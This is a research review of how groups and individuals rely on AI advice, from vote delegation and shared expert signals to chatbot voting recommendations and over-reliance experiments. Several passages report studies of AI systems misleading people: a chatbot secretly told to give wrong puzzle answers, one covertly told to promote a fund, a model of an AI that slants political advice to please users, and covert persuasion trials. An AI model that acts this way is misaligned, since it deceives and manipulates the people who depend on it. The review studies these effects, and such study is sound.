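The simple version also requires voters' errors to be independent. Strnad gives an example with 3,000 voters who are each right 52.5% of the time and one voter who is right 73.1% of the time. With the logarithmic weights, the group is right 99.7% of the time if all their errors are independent. If the 3,000 all rely on the same online post but keep their weights, the group is right only 52.5% of the time.

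### Delegating votes to an AI

A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no experiment in which people delegated votes to an AI. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes the closest experiments, in which groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Participants selected a ready-made artificial agent to play for them or programmed their own. Groups succeeded significantly more often with agents, yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. The review suggests they may have felt this way because some members ended up with much more than others.

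That experiment tests whether agents help people cooperate, not whether people can tell when an AI knows better. Two other papers cover AI agents that are supposed to represent their users' views, whereas a delegate in a common-interest decision is useful only if they know something the user doesn't. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews its user and then takes part in discussions when the user is absent. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) offers a theory of how much people will reveal about their preferences to such an agent, for decisions that have no right answer.

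### What separates success from failure

One condition is that the experts are sufficiently more accurate than everyone else. In the dot experiment, the experts' lead was too small to justify even one delegation in a group of five. In Berinsky and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate sixth of participants were right 88% of the time and the least accurate sixth 43%. An independent signal that is right 88% of the time is worth about five that are right 60% of the time, and a group gains by dropping votes that are wrong more often than right. The true gap was probably smaller, because each estimate rested on eight questions and some people will have scored high or low by luck.

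The number of experts matters because it limits how concentrated votes can become. If every member of a group delegated to the same AI system, they would be in the same position as the people in the star-shaped network, no matter how good their reasons for trusting the system.

Larger groups can tolerate more stray delegations to one person. Two delegations give that person a majority in a group of five, but it takes 50 in a group of 101. However, a habit of delegating to the same person half the time is just as dangerous in the larger group, and it reduces accuracy more, because large groups are more accurate than small ones when they vote directly.

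Finally, people need some way to tell who is more accurate. *How should we vote* (2022) found in simulations with artificial and real social networks that a group can do better than direct voting if it has some way to estimate its members' relative accuracy. Friends seem to have been able to do this for idioms but not for film music. Revel and colleagues also found that less confident people tended to delegate to more confident people, sometimes on tasks where the two were about equally accurate. They treat this finding as tentative because participants rated their confidence only after deciding whether to delegate, but it suggests that people may mistake confidence for accuracy when they have little other information.

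## What happens when every voter hears the same adviser?

As in the earlier example of five voters, a group whose members all follow the same adviser is only as accurate as that adviser, even though nobody has handed over a vote. The same can happen if most members ignore the adviser. Suppose that 10% of a very large group always vote for the adviser's answer. The rest vote on their own judgement and are right 55% of the time, with independent errors. When the adviser is wrong, only the other 90% can vote correctly, and 55% of 90% is 49.5%, just short of a majority. When the adviser is right, 59.5% of the group vote correctly. The group is therefore only as accurate as the adviser. In a very large group, this happens whenever the share of followers exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the accuracy of everyone else. The threshold is 9% if p is 0.55, 17% if it is 0.60 and 23% if it is 0.65.

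### Committees with a shared expert signal

*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) tested how people vote when they all hear the same expert. Participants at the University of Edinburgh formed committees of 7 or 15 and voted on whether a blue or a yellow box held a prize. In every round, each member received a private signal that was right 65% of the time. In the main version, all members also saw one shared signal that was right 70% of the time. The paper calls this the expert signal, but participants knew it only as "public information". They knew how accurate both signals were, and they could not talk to each other or abstain.

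The expert was more accurate than any one member but less accurate than the whole committee. If everyone votes on their private signal, a committee of 7 is right 80.0% of the time and a committee of 15 is right 88.7%.

Even so, everyone ignoring the expert is not an equilibrium, because when the other members' signals are evenly split, the expert's 70% outweighs a member's own 65%.

In the efficient equilibrium, members whose own signal disagrees with the expert's randomly follow the expert 6% of the time in committees of 7 and 3% of the time in committees of 15. The rate settles there because the more often members follow the expert, the more strongly an even split suggests that the expert is wrong. If many members lean towards the expert's answer and half the votes still go the other way, many private signals must contradict it.

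In another equilibrium, called "obedient," everyone always follows the expert, so no member can change the result alone and the committee is right 70% of the time.

The table shows how a committee's accuracy depends on how often its members follow the adviser. It assumes that members always vote for a colour when both signals point to it.

| How often members follow the expert when their own signal disagrees | 7 members | 15 members |
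|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| At the best rate (6% and 3%) | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| A quarter of the time | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| Half the time | 73.4% | 72.2% |
| Always | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The expert can therefore add very little here, but following it too often can reduce a 15-member committee's chance of deciding correctly by almost 19 percentage points. Kawamura and Vlaseros chose the accuracies to produce this contrast and give participants a strong reason not to defer.

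### What the committees did

When the two signals disagreed, participants still followed the expert 65% of the time in committees of 7 and 69% in committees of 15. These rates hardly changed over 60 rounds, although the same people stayed together and saw the right answer and the vote count after every round. Twenty-three of the 90 participants in committees of 15 always voted with the expert.

Committees of 7 chose the expert's box in 97.8% of their decisions, and committees of 15 chose it in all 360 of theirs. In the efficient equilibrium, committees of either size would have agreed with the expert only about two thirds of the time. Other committees played without an expert for direct comparison.

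| | 7 members, no expert | 7 members, expert | 15 members, no expert | 15 members, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 70.0% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy if all had voted on their private signals | 79.7% | 82.0% | 87.8% | 88.3% |

In committees of 15, the expert lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, but only three committees of that size played without an expert. In committees of 7, the difference was not significant. The 7-member committees without an expert did badly because their members voted against their only signal 15% of the time.

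In a committee of 15, a member whose own signal disagreed with the expert would have done better to vote on that signal. If the other fourteen voted at the average rates, the expert was more than 90% likely to be wrong when they split evenly. But they would split evenly in fewer than one decision in a hundred, so a member who voted against the expert would almost never see it change the outcome.

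### Why they followed the expert

Two further versions, with committees of 15, tested possible reasons why members followed the expert's shared signal. In one, that signal was right only 60% of the time, less often than each member's own. When the two signals disagreed, members followed their own 82% of the time, so they had not been following the expert's signal merely because everyone could see it.

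The remaining 18% may still have lowered the committees' accuracy. These committees were right 75.0% of the time, but would have been right 90.6% of the time if they had followed only their private signals. Some of that gap was bad luck, since the voting rates imply an accuracy of about 82%. But 82% is still well below what they could have achieved by ignoring the adviser, which was less accurate than every member.

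In the other version, Kawamura and Vlaseros made the expert's information less prominent. They told participants once, at the start, that the computer would put the prize in the blue box 70% of the time, and then showed only the private signal on screen. This is mathematically equivalent to an expert who always says blue and is right 70% of the time. Participants followed their own signal in 60% of disagreements, compared with 31% when the expert's signal appeared in every round. Committees still chose the blue box 92% of the time, but they were right in 80.6% of decisions. This suggests that people would defer less to an AI if its advice were less prominent, though the experiment did not involve an AI.

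In the most informative test, a questionnaire with payments for good answers, 135 participants chose how a computer should cast all fifteen votes. The computer could either follow the shared signal, which was right 70% of the time, or use the fifteen private signals, which would have made the majority right 89% of the time. Participants had to work out for themselves that using the private signals was better, and 82 chose the shared signal. Since the computer would cast every vote, worries about how other people would vote can't explain this choice. These participants underestimated how much a majority gains from separate pieces of evidence, which is a different mistake from correlation neglect.

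When the shared signal was right only 60% of the time, more than 80% of participants correctly preferred pooling. Many therefore seem to have compared the shared signal with a single private one and chosen the more accurate.

Among participants who had played with the 70% expert, those who answered both questions correctly followed it in 54% of disagreements, compared with 79% for the others. Understanding the value of pooling helped, but even those who understood it followed the expert far more often than the efficient rate of 3%. Across all three versions, only 29% of those who preferred pooling to the 70% signal thought most of their committee would agree. Kawamura and Vlaseros suggest that such people felt stuck because their own votes could not change the outcome. But the questionnaire came after the game, so some participants may have answered in line with how they had already been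 voting.

A group can still benefit from following a shared adviser. A committee of 7 with these private signals does better by always following the adviser than by ignoring it if the adviser is right more than 80% of the time. Above about 92%, always following it is the best plan that all members can share. For a committee of 15, the two thresholds are 89% and 99.3%. If members don't know how accurate an AI is, they have to guess whether it meets these thresholds, and the dot experiment suggests that people may overestimate its accuracy.

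### How another independent expert can help

Kawamura and Vlaseros gave members their private signals for free. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to spend time or money to form a judgement, and they have little reason to do so if they will follow an adviser anyway.

*When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?* (Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner, 2026) studies this problem with a model of shareholders voting on a proposal from the company's board. Shareholders can buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, such as ISS and Glass Lewis. Critics worry that these firms discourage shareholders from doing their own research. In the model, a proxy adviser can encourage them to do it, because without one the shareholders follow the board.

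Suppose the board is right 75% of the time, and a shareholder who does research is right 60% of the time. By the same reasoning as in the Edinburgh committees, a shareholder whose vote could change the result should side with the better-informed board, so doing research is pointless. Since every shareholder faces the same choice, they all approve whatever the board proposes, and the company's decisions are right 75% of the time.

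Now suppose there is also a proxy adviser who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the board's. If the adviser agrees with the board, shareholders approve the proposal without further research. If the adviser disagrees, the two opinions nearly cancel, and the odds that the board is right are (0.75 × 0.30) to (0.25 × 0.70), or about 1.29 to 1. A shareholder's own research is worth odds of 1.5 to 1, enough to outweigh this, so all the shareholders do research and vote on what they find.

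The board and the adviser are both right in 52.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.70), and they disagree in 40%. The company's accuracy is therefore 0.525 + 0.40 × M, where M is the accuracy of a majority of shareholders who have done research.

| Number of shareholders | Board only | Board and proxy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.798 |
| 21 | 0.750 | 0.855 |
| 101 | 0.750 | 0.917 |

Accuracy cannot exceed 0.925, however many shareholders there are, because the board and the adviser are both wrong in 7.5% of cases and no shareholder then does any research. Most of the improvement comes from the research that shareholders do in response to disagreement between the board and the adviser.

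For this to work, the adviser must be about as accurate as the board, which in the example means being right between 67% and 82% of the time. If the adviser is less accurate, its objection does not cast enough doubt on the board's proposal to make research worthwhile, and if it is more accurate, shareholders would rather follow it than do research. But if everyone else follows the adviser, each shareholder can save the subscription fee without changing the result. They all stop subscribing and go back to approving the board's proposals, so even an adviser who is right 90% of the time does not improve the result.

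That result depends on all shareholders behaving alike. If some can specialise in research while others follow the board or the adviser, the group uses more of the adviser's information. In that case, an adviser who reports early never lowers the best accuracy the group can reach.

The advice also has to arrive while shareholders still have time to do research, and the research has to be very cheap. With 21 shareholders, research is sure to be worthwhile only if it costs each of them less than about 0.008% of what the right decision is worth to the company. An adviser can also do harm if the board's proposals are nearly uninformative. Shareholders would then do their own research if they had no adviser, but they lose the incentive when they can hear from one who is better informed than any one of them.

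Buechel and colleagues' result is theoretical, and it assumes that people vote on their own findings when the board and the adviser disagree. The Edinburgh committees give some reason to doubt this assumption, since their members had free evidence of their own and mostly followed whichever signal was more accurate. The theory suggests using an AI system to challenge a recommendation that a group would otherwise accept, and leaving time to investigate when the two conflict. This extension to AI is an inference, and it would fail if the AI and the original adviser tended to make the same mistakes.

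### Voters who consult chatbots

Voters want different things, so an election, unlike the decisions discussed so far, may have no answer that is right for everybody. Voters can still be wrong about what a proposal would do or which party shares their views, and a popular chatbot could mislead many of them in the same direction.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey of 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. It estimates that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information directly relevant to their choice. If all of them had voted as one adviser recommended, they would have exceeded the 9% threshold in the opening example. But people who ask a chatbot for information don't necessarily follow its advice, and different people use different chatbots.

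Different chatbots can still give the same advice. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of eleven parties in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. They used 36,300 invented voter profiles, which varied by gender, region and whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside. Most profiles also included a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on the issue the voter considered most important.

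All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning profiles. Opposing a constitutional amendment, for example, raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on this and several other issues. According to Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), the Communist Party holds only about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house. Miyazaki and Hall found the same pattern in March 2026 with the leading models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

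When profiles included no political opinion, three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democrats more than any other party and the other two usually declined to choose, so the models did not simply favour the left.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to the sources the models can read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are free and open to AI systems, while many large newspapers block them. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The party's site was among the most cited. But both versions of xAI's Grok linked to national newspapers more than to any other type of source, and one of those versions showed the strongest shift towards the Communists.

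Whatever the cause, the result shows how a shared adviser can concentrate votes without making an obvious mistake. When three parties suit voters about equally well, voters deciding separately will pick different ones, but these models nearly always picked the same one. A voter who checked the answer with another company's chatbot would probably have got the same one, and could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

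Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection regulator compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice websites and found similar concentration in the chatbots' advice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases.

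### What voters learn from chatbots

Evidence on what people learn from chatbots is more reassuring. In randomised trials by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety.

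These findings are compatible with the Japanese ones. A chatbot can be accurate about whether a vaccine is safe and still steer many voters with similar opinions toward one party. The British trials were also short, and they tested knowledge of particular claims, not the chatbot's advice on whom to vote for.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran an experiment that was closer to a real vote. In October 2024 they enrolled 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three measures on the state's November ballot, which concerned the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Participants answered questions about their measure using either the official voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide.

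BallotBot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, but raised it from about 76% to 89% on harder ones. It also reduced how often people were highly certain of a wrong answer to the harder questions, from 25% to 11%. A week later, without either source to consult, the two groups did equally well, so the chatbot had helped people find information but not remember it. The conditions were probably favourable, because the researchers had given BallotBot a reliable source, whereas the chatbots in Japan had to find their own.

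After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or on which side they chose. The estimates were imprecise, and 38% of the original participants had dropped out by then. BallotBot was also designed to explain the measures, not to recommend a vote.

Persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion more directly. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that enrolled 4,423 registered American voters. That experiment tested covert persuasion, though, and people may trust advice more when they have asked for it.

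A chatbot may also adapt its advice to the person asking. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and making users feel good about what they hear. The AI slants its messages towards what each user would like to believe, and users learn less from it even if they recognise the slant. Voters would then share errors mainly with people of similar politics. These errors might partly cancel out across the electorate, but each group's votes would still reflect less independent evidence than the same number of independently informed votes.

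None of these studies measures deference in actual votes. To do that, researchers would have to record how people intended to vote, randomly assign some of them a chatbot's recommendation, and find out how many changed their vote to match it.

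## Do individuals follow AI advice more than its accuracy warrants?

Researchers can't easily measure how a chatbot's recommendation changes a vote, but in experiments on individuals they can compare the advice each person received with the answer that person then gave. Such experiments gave conflicting results long before chatbots existed. In Ilan Yaniv's studies of human advice, from around 2000, people made an estimate, saw someone else's and could then revise their own, and they usually revised it too little. A 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal reported the same pattern across the field. Psychologists who studied automation, for example in cockpits, worried more about operators making the opposite mistake and accepting a system's errors without checking them.

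### Puzzles with a secretly unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) report much-discussed evidence of over-reliance in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

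Some participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, a 2024 model) on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT, which they consulted on just over half the puzzles. Those working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with ChatGPT answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

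ChatGPT also made people surer of themselves. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, and it did not fall significantly among people who faced more wrong answers. (In other experiments, people with AI advice have also given fewer "I don't know" answers.)

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The first two columns of the table cover only puzzles on which participants consulted ChatGPT.

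| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Accuracy without ChatGPT | Average accuracy with ChatGPT available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% | 50% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% | 63% |

Time pressure made people less accurate with or without ChatGPT, but did not reliably change how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. The bonus and feedback together raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The same participants received both, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. A bonus gives people a reason to think harder, while feedback can also teach them that the chatbot makes mistakes.

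The 80% figure includes some wrong answers that participants would have given anyway, since they didn't answer before seeing the advice. This is especially likely because ChatGPT's errors were ones people are tempted to make themselves. In the first experiment, people consulted ChatGPT and accepted its answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong, but their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone, so roughly a third of the accepted errors replaced a right answer.

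The last two columns also show that access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly raised average accuracy in four of the five conditions. In the first experiment, the average person was right 46% of the time and ChatGPT 50%, so by the rule for a lone decider, someone who couldn't check either answer did well to follow ChatGPT. Participants also had reason to expect ChatGPT to be right much more than half the time, because they didn't know about the hidden instructions. The experiments show that people often missed errors they could have caught with simple arithmetic, but not that they followed ChatGPT more often than its apparent accuracy justified.

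### Expert quiz players

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 quiz matches between teams of people and AI agents, in which people rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. The 23 players were experienced competitors. Each team picked two of 16 agents, whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%.

The people on a team agreed on an answer by themselves, saw the answers of two AI agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They did this 1,440 times. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.5%.

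Their judgement was good overall. According to Gor and colleagues' earlier preprint, the people were right 43% of the time before seeing the advice and 82% afterwards. At least one of their two agents was right 78% of the time, so the teams did better than if they had always known which agent to believe.

Both error rates are low partly because most of the cases where a team could have erred were easy. The preprint gives a breakdown, though its totals differ slightly (3.9% and 1.7%). In 604 of the 666 cases where a team started out right, at least one agent agreed with it. In the other 62, neither agent agreed, and the team abandoned its right answer 13% of the time.

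Missed suggestions were also concentrated in a few cases. About half came from the 31 cases in which one agent backed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The team kept its wrong answer in 20 of them. Teams that were unsure of their wrong answer failed to switch only 1% of the time, compared with 17% for confident teams.

In another phase of the same matches, teams could delegate to an agent, which answered for the team without anyone seeing the answer first. A wrong answer could lose the team points, but teams could prevent this by muting the agent. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than would have been best, so players who seldom accepted a wrong answer they could inspect often let a poor agent answer unseen for too long.

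### A chatbot with a fund to promote

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), investors first set an amount to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If the index doesn't change, someone investing 50 units per period keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units per purchase with A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with B. Because both funds track the same index, A is better for this investor whatever the index does. For anyone investing 67 units or more per period, B is better.

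The researchers instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen fund. Investors didn't know about the instruction. Each human adviser was also randomly assigned a fund and received £2.50 if the investor picked it. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund, which was 64% without advice.

| Adviser | Promotes the better fund | Promotes the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
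| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on what it promoted. Ordinary participants influenced people's choices less in both directions. The professionals' influence was closer to the chatbot's, though only 200 investors were paired with a professional.

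Since the chatbot promoted the better fund only about half the time, investors who couldn't judge its arguments would have done better to ignore it. When it promoted the worse fund, investors chose that fund about two thirds of the time. This is a clearer case of people following advice more than its accuracy warranted than the puzzles are, although the investors had no record from which to estimate that accuracy. Those who saw the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice, but knowing this made no measurable difference.

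Among investors putting in at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Without advice, only 28% of those investing smaller amounts chose the better fund, which suggests that many people in both groups simply picked the lower percentage fee. That rule gives the right answer for large amounts, but people who rely on it have little basis for rejecting a persuasive argument for the other fund. The drop from 88% to 48% therefore doesn't show that the chatbot talked well-informed people out of sound reasoning.

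Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. These ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage over human advisers, but the same model had written the chatbot's messages and may have rated its own style more highly.

### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

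Always following the AI would have closed that second gap, so judged by average accuracy, people relied on the AI too little when it outperformed them. Much of the loss may still have come from accepting the AI's mistakes, as Guo and colleagues noted of similar results.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. Both used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time when working alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

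Assuming the people's errors and the AI's were independent, people judging reviews reached the right answer in about 60% of the cases where only one of the two was right. Always following the AI would have given them 69%. People judging birds reached the right answer in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

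More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. It also combines accuracy with other measures, such as speed and creative quality, so it indicates that people and AI are generally hard to combine well, but doesn't measure precisely how much trust is misplaced.

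### Putting the results on one scale

The quiz teams' 1.5% and the puzzle solvers' 80% are not comparable, because the 1.5% includes cases in which the AI agents supported the right answer and the 80% includes people who would have been wrong anyway. A fairer comparison uses the two rates from the appropriateness view, expressed here as wrong answers corrected and right answers lost. For the puzzles and the funds, both rates can be estimated from the accuracy of people who had no advice. For the quiz, the figure for lost answers comes from the 62 cases in which neither agent supported the team.

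| | Wrong answers corrected by right advice | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, ChatGPT (first experiment) | 46% | 31% |
| Funds, neutral chatbot | 65% | 46% |
| Funds, ordinary participant | 45% | 23% |
| Quiz, two AI agents | 94% | 13% |

The studies still differ on this scale, but by much less. In every row, correct advice had more effect than wrong advice, so people were not following it blindly. If they kept responding the same way, ChatGPT would improve the puzzle solvers' average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, while the neutral chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time to help investors.

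By the same calculation, people in the third puzzle experiment lost about the same share of their right answers to wrong advice with the bonus and feedback (29%) as without them (28%). People who received both rejected far more wrong advice, but they were also much better at the puzzles without ChatGPT, so they had more right answers to lose. The estimate is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without ChatGPT.

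### Answering before seeing the advice

People who have already given an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. This fits the overall pattern, since the quiz teams and the participants in Yaniv's studies answered before getting advice, while the puzzle solvers and investors did not. It also fits an experiment in which people whose answer was contradicted by correct advice adopted that advice only 34% of the time.

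But the quiz teams accepted right advice more readily than anyone else in the table, which would be surprising if answering first made people stubborn. Their confidence seems to have mattered more than answering first, since the unsure teams had also answered first and almost always switched. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice first. The quiz players also differed from the other participants because they were experts and discussed each question as a team.

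### Hard questions and ones that people can check

Difficulty alone explains little, because the quiz teams and the puzzle solvers were about equally accurate without advice, at 43% and 46%. Whether people realise they don't know the answer may matter more. A quiz player who can't recall a name knows it, and the teams were unsure about roughly four fifths of their wrong first answers. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents may feel certain, and a chatbot that gives the same answer adds to that certainty.

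The best evidence on checking comes from *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), in which 917 people answered questions about short online videos. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. One group's assistant gave right answers in the first two rounds and then, without warning, mostly wrong ones in the third.

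When the assistant gave wrong answers, people who had watched the part of the video containing the answer were 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than people without the assistant. Among those who hadn't watched it, accuracy fell by about 30 points, to around 20%. For the longer videos, wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 6% among people who had watched the relevant part and by about 60% among those who had not. Yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 with or without the assistant, even when the assistant was wrong.

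Nobody in this experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, so that explanation can't account for the difference. But people chose whether to watch the video, and those who did may have been more careful in general. Everyone could open the video with one click, anyone could have tested the 10-cent answer by adding up the prices, and comparing the funds took two multiplications. Having a way to check isn't enough, though, because people also have to know how to check and think it worth the trouble, which is less likely after two rounds of good answers.

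### How often the AI is right

The puzzle and fund experiments used advisers that were right about half the time, far less often than people would expect of a popular chatbot. Participants who relied on their usual expectations would have followed these advisers too often, even if those expectations were sensible outside the laboratory. The quiz players, however, saw the same agents answer many questions. When their two agents disagreed, they picked the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% later. This suggests that experience of an AI's accuracy helps, but none of these studies both varied the accuracy between groups of participants and told them what it was.

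When people know nothing about an AI's ability, they may also judge it in a way that suits them. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), 5,639 people across two experiments faced a choice between two donations to children's charities. Some could delegate the choice to another participant, and others to an AI whose quality they knew nothing about. People delegated more often to the AI, and they rated its moral abilities higher when they had the option of delegating to it. The choice had no right answer, so the experiments can't show that people delegated too much, but they suggest that wanting to delegate can inflate people's opinion of the adviser.

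The AI's accuracy also affects which mistake researchers find, even if people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose also that they follow the AI in 80% of their disagreements and cannot tell when it is right.

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
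| Right answers given up for wrong advice, per 100 questions | 24 | 2.4 |
| Right advice rejected, per 100 questions | 4 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy | 52% | 88% |
| Accuracy if they always trusted themselves | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if they always followed the AI | 50% | 95% |

Someone who follows a good AI and a poor one equally often relies too little on the good one and too much on the poor one, which they would do better to ignore. Experiments in which the AI fails half the time are therefore likely to find over-reliance, while those in which the AI is much better than the participants are likely to find that people reject too much good advice.

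## Does AI advice make people less willing to abstain?

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people solved the puzzles, but not how often they declined to answer. Saying "I don't know" is the closest a person deciding alone can come to abstaining. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested whether AI advice discourages this. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about films and could always decline to answer.

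### Questions chosen to mislead the AI

The questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language models tend to make them up. The AI in these experiments was Step 3.5 Flash, though participants never saw its name. It got the questions wrong almost every time.

Participants typed their answers. The researchers counted blank responses, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining to answer, but counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers.

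In Study 1a, half the participants could send each question to the AI before answering. The AI failed to respond to about 10% of these requests, so the later experiments used three recorded AI answers per question and showed participants one at random. Participants saw this advice only if they asked for it, except in Study 4, where it appeared beside every question. For example, the recorded answers for the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

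Studies 2, 3 and 4 also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Shares in the table are out of all six questions.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b (replication) | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
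| Study 2, no incentives | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, incentives | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no incentives | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, incentives | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no incentives | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, incentives | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. In Study 3 without incentives, the share of questions answered wrongly rose from 41% to 88%, while the share declined fell by 30 percentage points and the share answered correctly fell by 17. The advice therefore misled some people who would have been right, as well as people who would have said they didn't know.

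Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or incentives, their average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of answers they got right. With AI, it was 76, although they got only 10% of answers right.

Participants in Study 2 declined to answer less often than the others even without AI, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the fall in declined questions from 44% to 3% alongside the rise in confidence, but these results come from different experiments. In Study 2, which measured confidence, the share of declined questions fell from 17% to 1%.

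### Rewards and penalties

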